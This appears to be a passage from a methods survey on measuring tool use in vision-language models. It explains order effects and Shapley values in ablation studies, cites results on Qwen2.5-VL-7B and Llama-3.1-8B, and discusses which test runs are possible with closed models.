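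The effect of a change can depend on the order in which changes are made, so effects measured separately need not add up to the total. Starting from 61% with neither change, adding only real observations raises the score by 5 points and adding only extra rounds lowers it by 3, and these effects sum to a gain of 2. Starting from 70% with both, removing only the real observations lowers the score by 12 points and removing only the extra rounds lowers it by 4, and these sum to a loss of 16. The actual difference between having both and having neither is 9 points.

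Shao and colleagues' results contain a striking example of this. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on tool calls with different parts of the text removed, and tested them on V* with no returned images:

| Text of the training calls | V* score |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and code | 77.0 |
| Reasoning only | 67.0 |
| Code only | 64.9 |
| Neither | 79.1 |

Removing the code from the training data lowers the score by 10 points if the reasoning is still there and raises it by 14 if the reasoning is already gone. Each copy was trained only once, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise. The copy trained on neither code nor reasoning had gone back to answering directly, which may be why it was not harmed.

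One solution is to average each part's effect over every possible order of adding the parts, which gives its Shapley value. In the invented example, that is 8.5 points for real observations and 0.5 for extra rounds. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) did this for five parts of a text-only agent by running all 32 combinations. For Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, tool use had by far the largest value, and planning instructions had a slightly negative one.

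Order may matter less in some systems than these examples suggest. A model that gave each of Liu's five parts a fixed effect explained about 92% of the variation between combinations. An average can also hide how much a change would help a particular developer. In the invented example, extra rounds add 0.5 points on average, but 4 points for a developer who already has working crops.

### Which runs are possible for closed models

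A tester who supplies the tools and runs the harness can do every run on the ladder with a closed model. The model's provider receives only the prompts and observations, while the tester decides what each call returns and when to stop. Zhang and colleagues ran all their conditions on GPT-4.1-mini this way, and Chen and colleagues returned black crops to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Replacement doesn't work with tools that run inside the provider's own service, so Wang and colleagues describe o3 and o4-mini as closed to such tests. For many commercial products, testers therefore have to measure the practical gain with the provider's tools and the evidence gain with their own. A model may be better at using one set than the other.

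Voting and repeated attempts need only more money, but researchers can only approximately match their cost to that of a tool run when the provider's token counts are unreliable, as they were for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Researchers can also send the base model full-resolution tiles.

Measures that need the model's token probabilities can't usually be computed. Two examples are Visual Evidence Gain and a similar measure from Zhao and colleagues, which compares the probability of the model's next stretch of reasoning after the real crop with its probability after crops from elsewhere in the picture. Retraining a model with a line of text in place of every image, as Shao and colleagues did, requires access to its weights.
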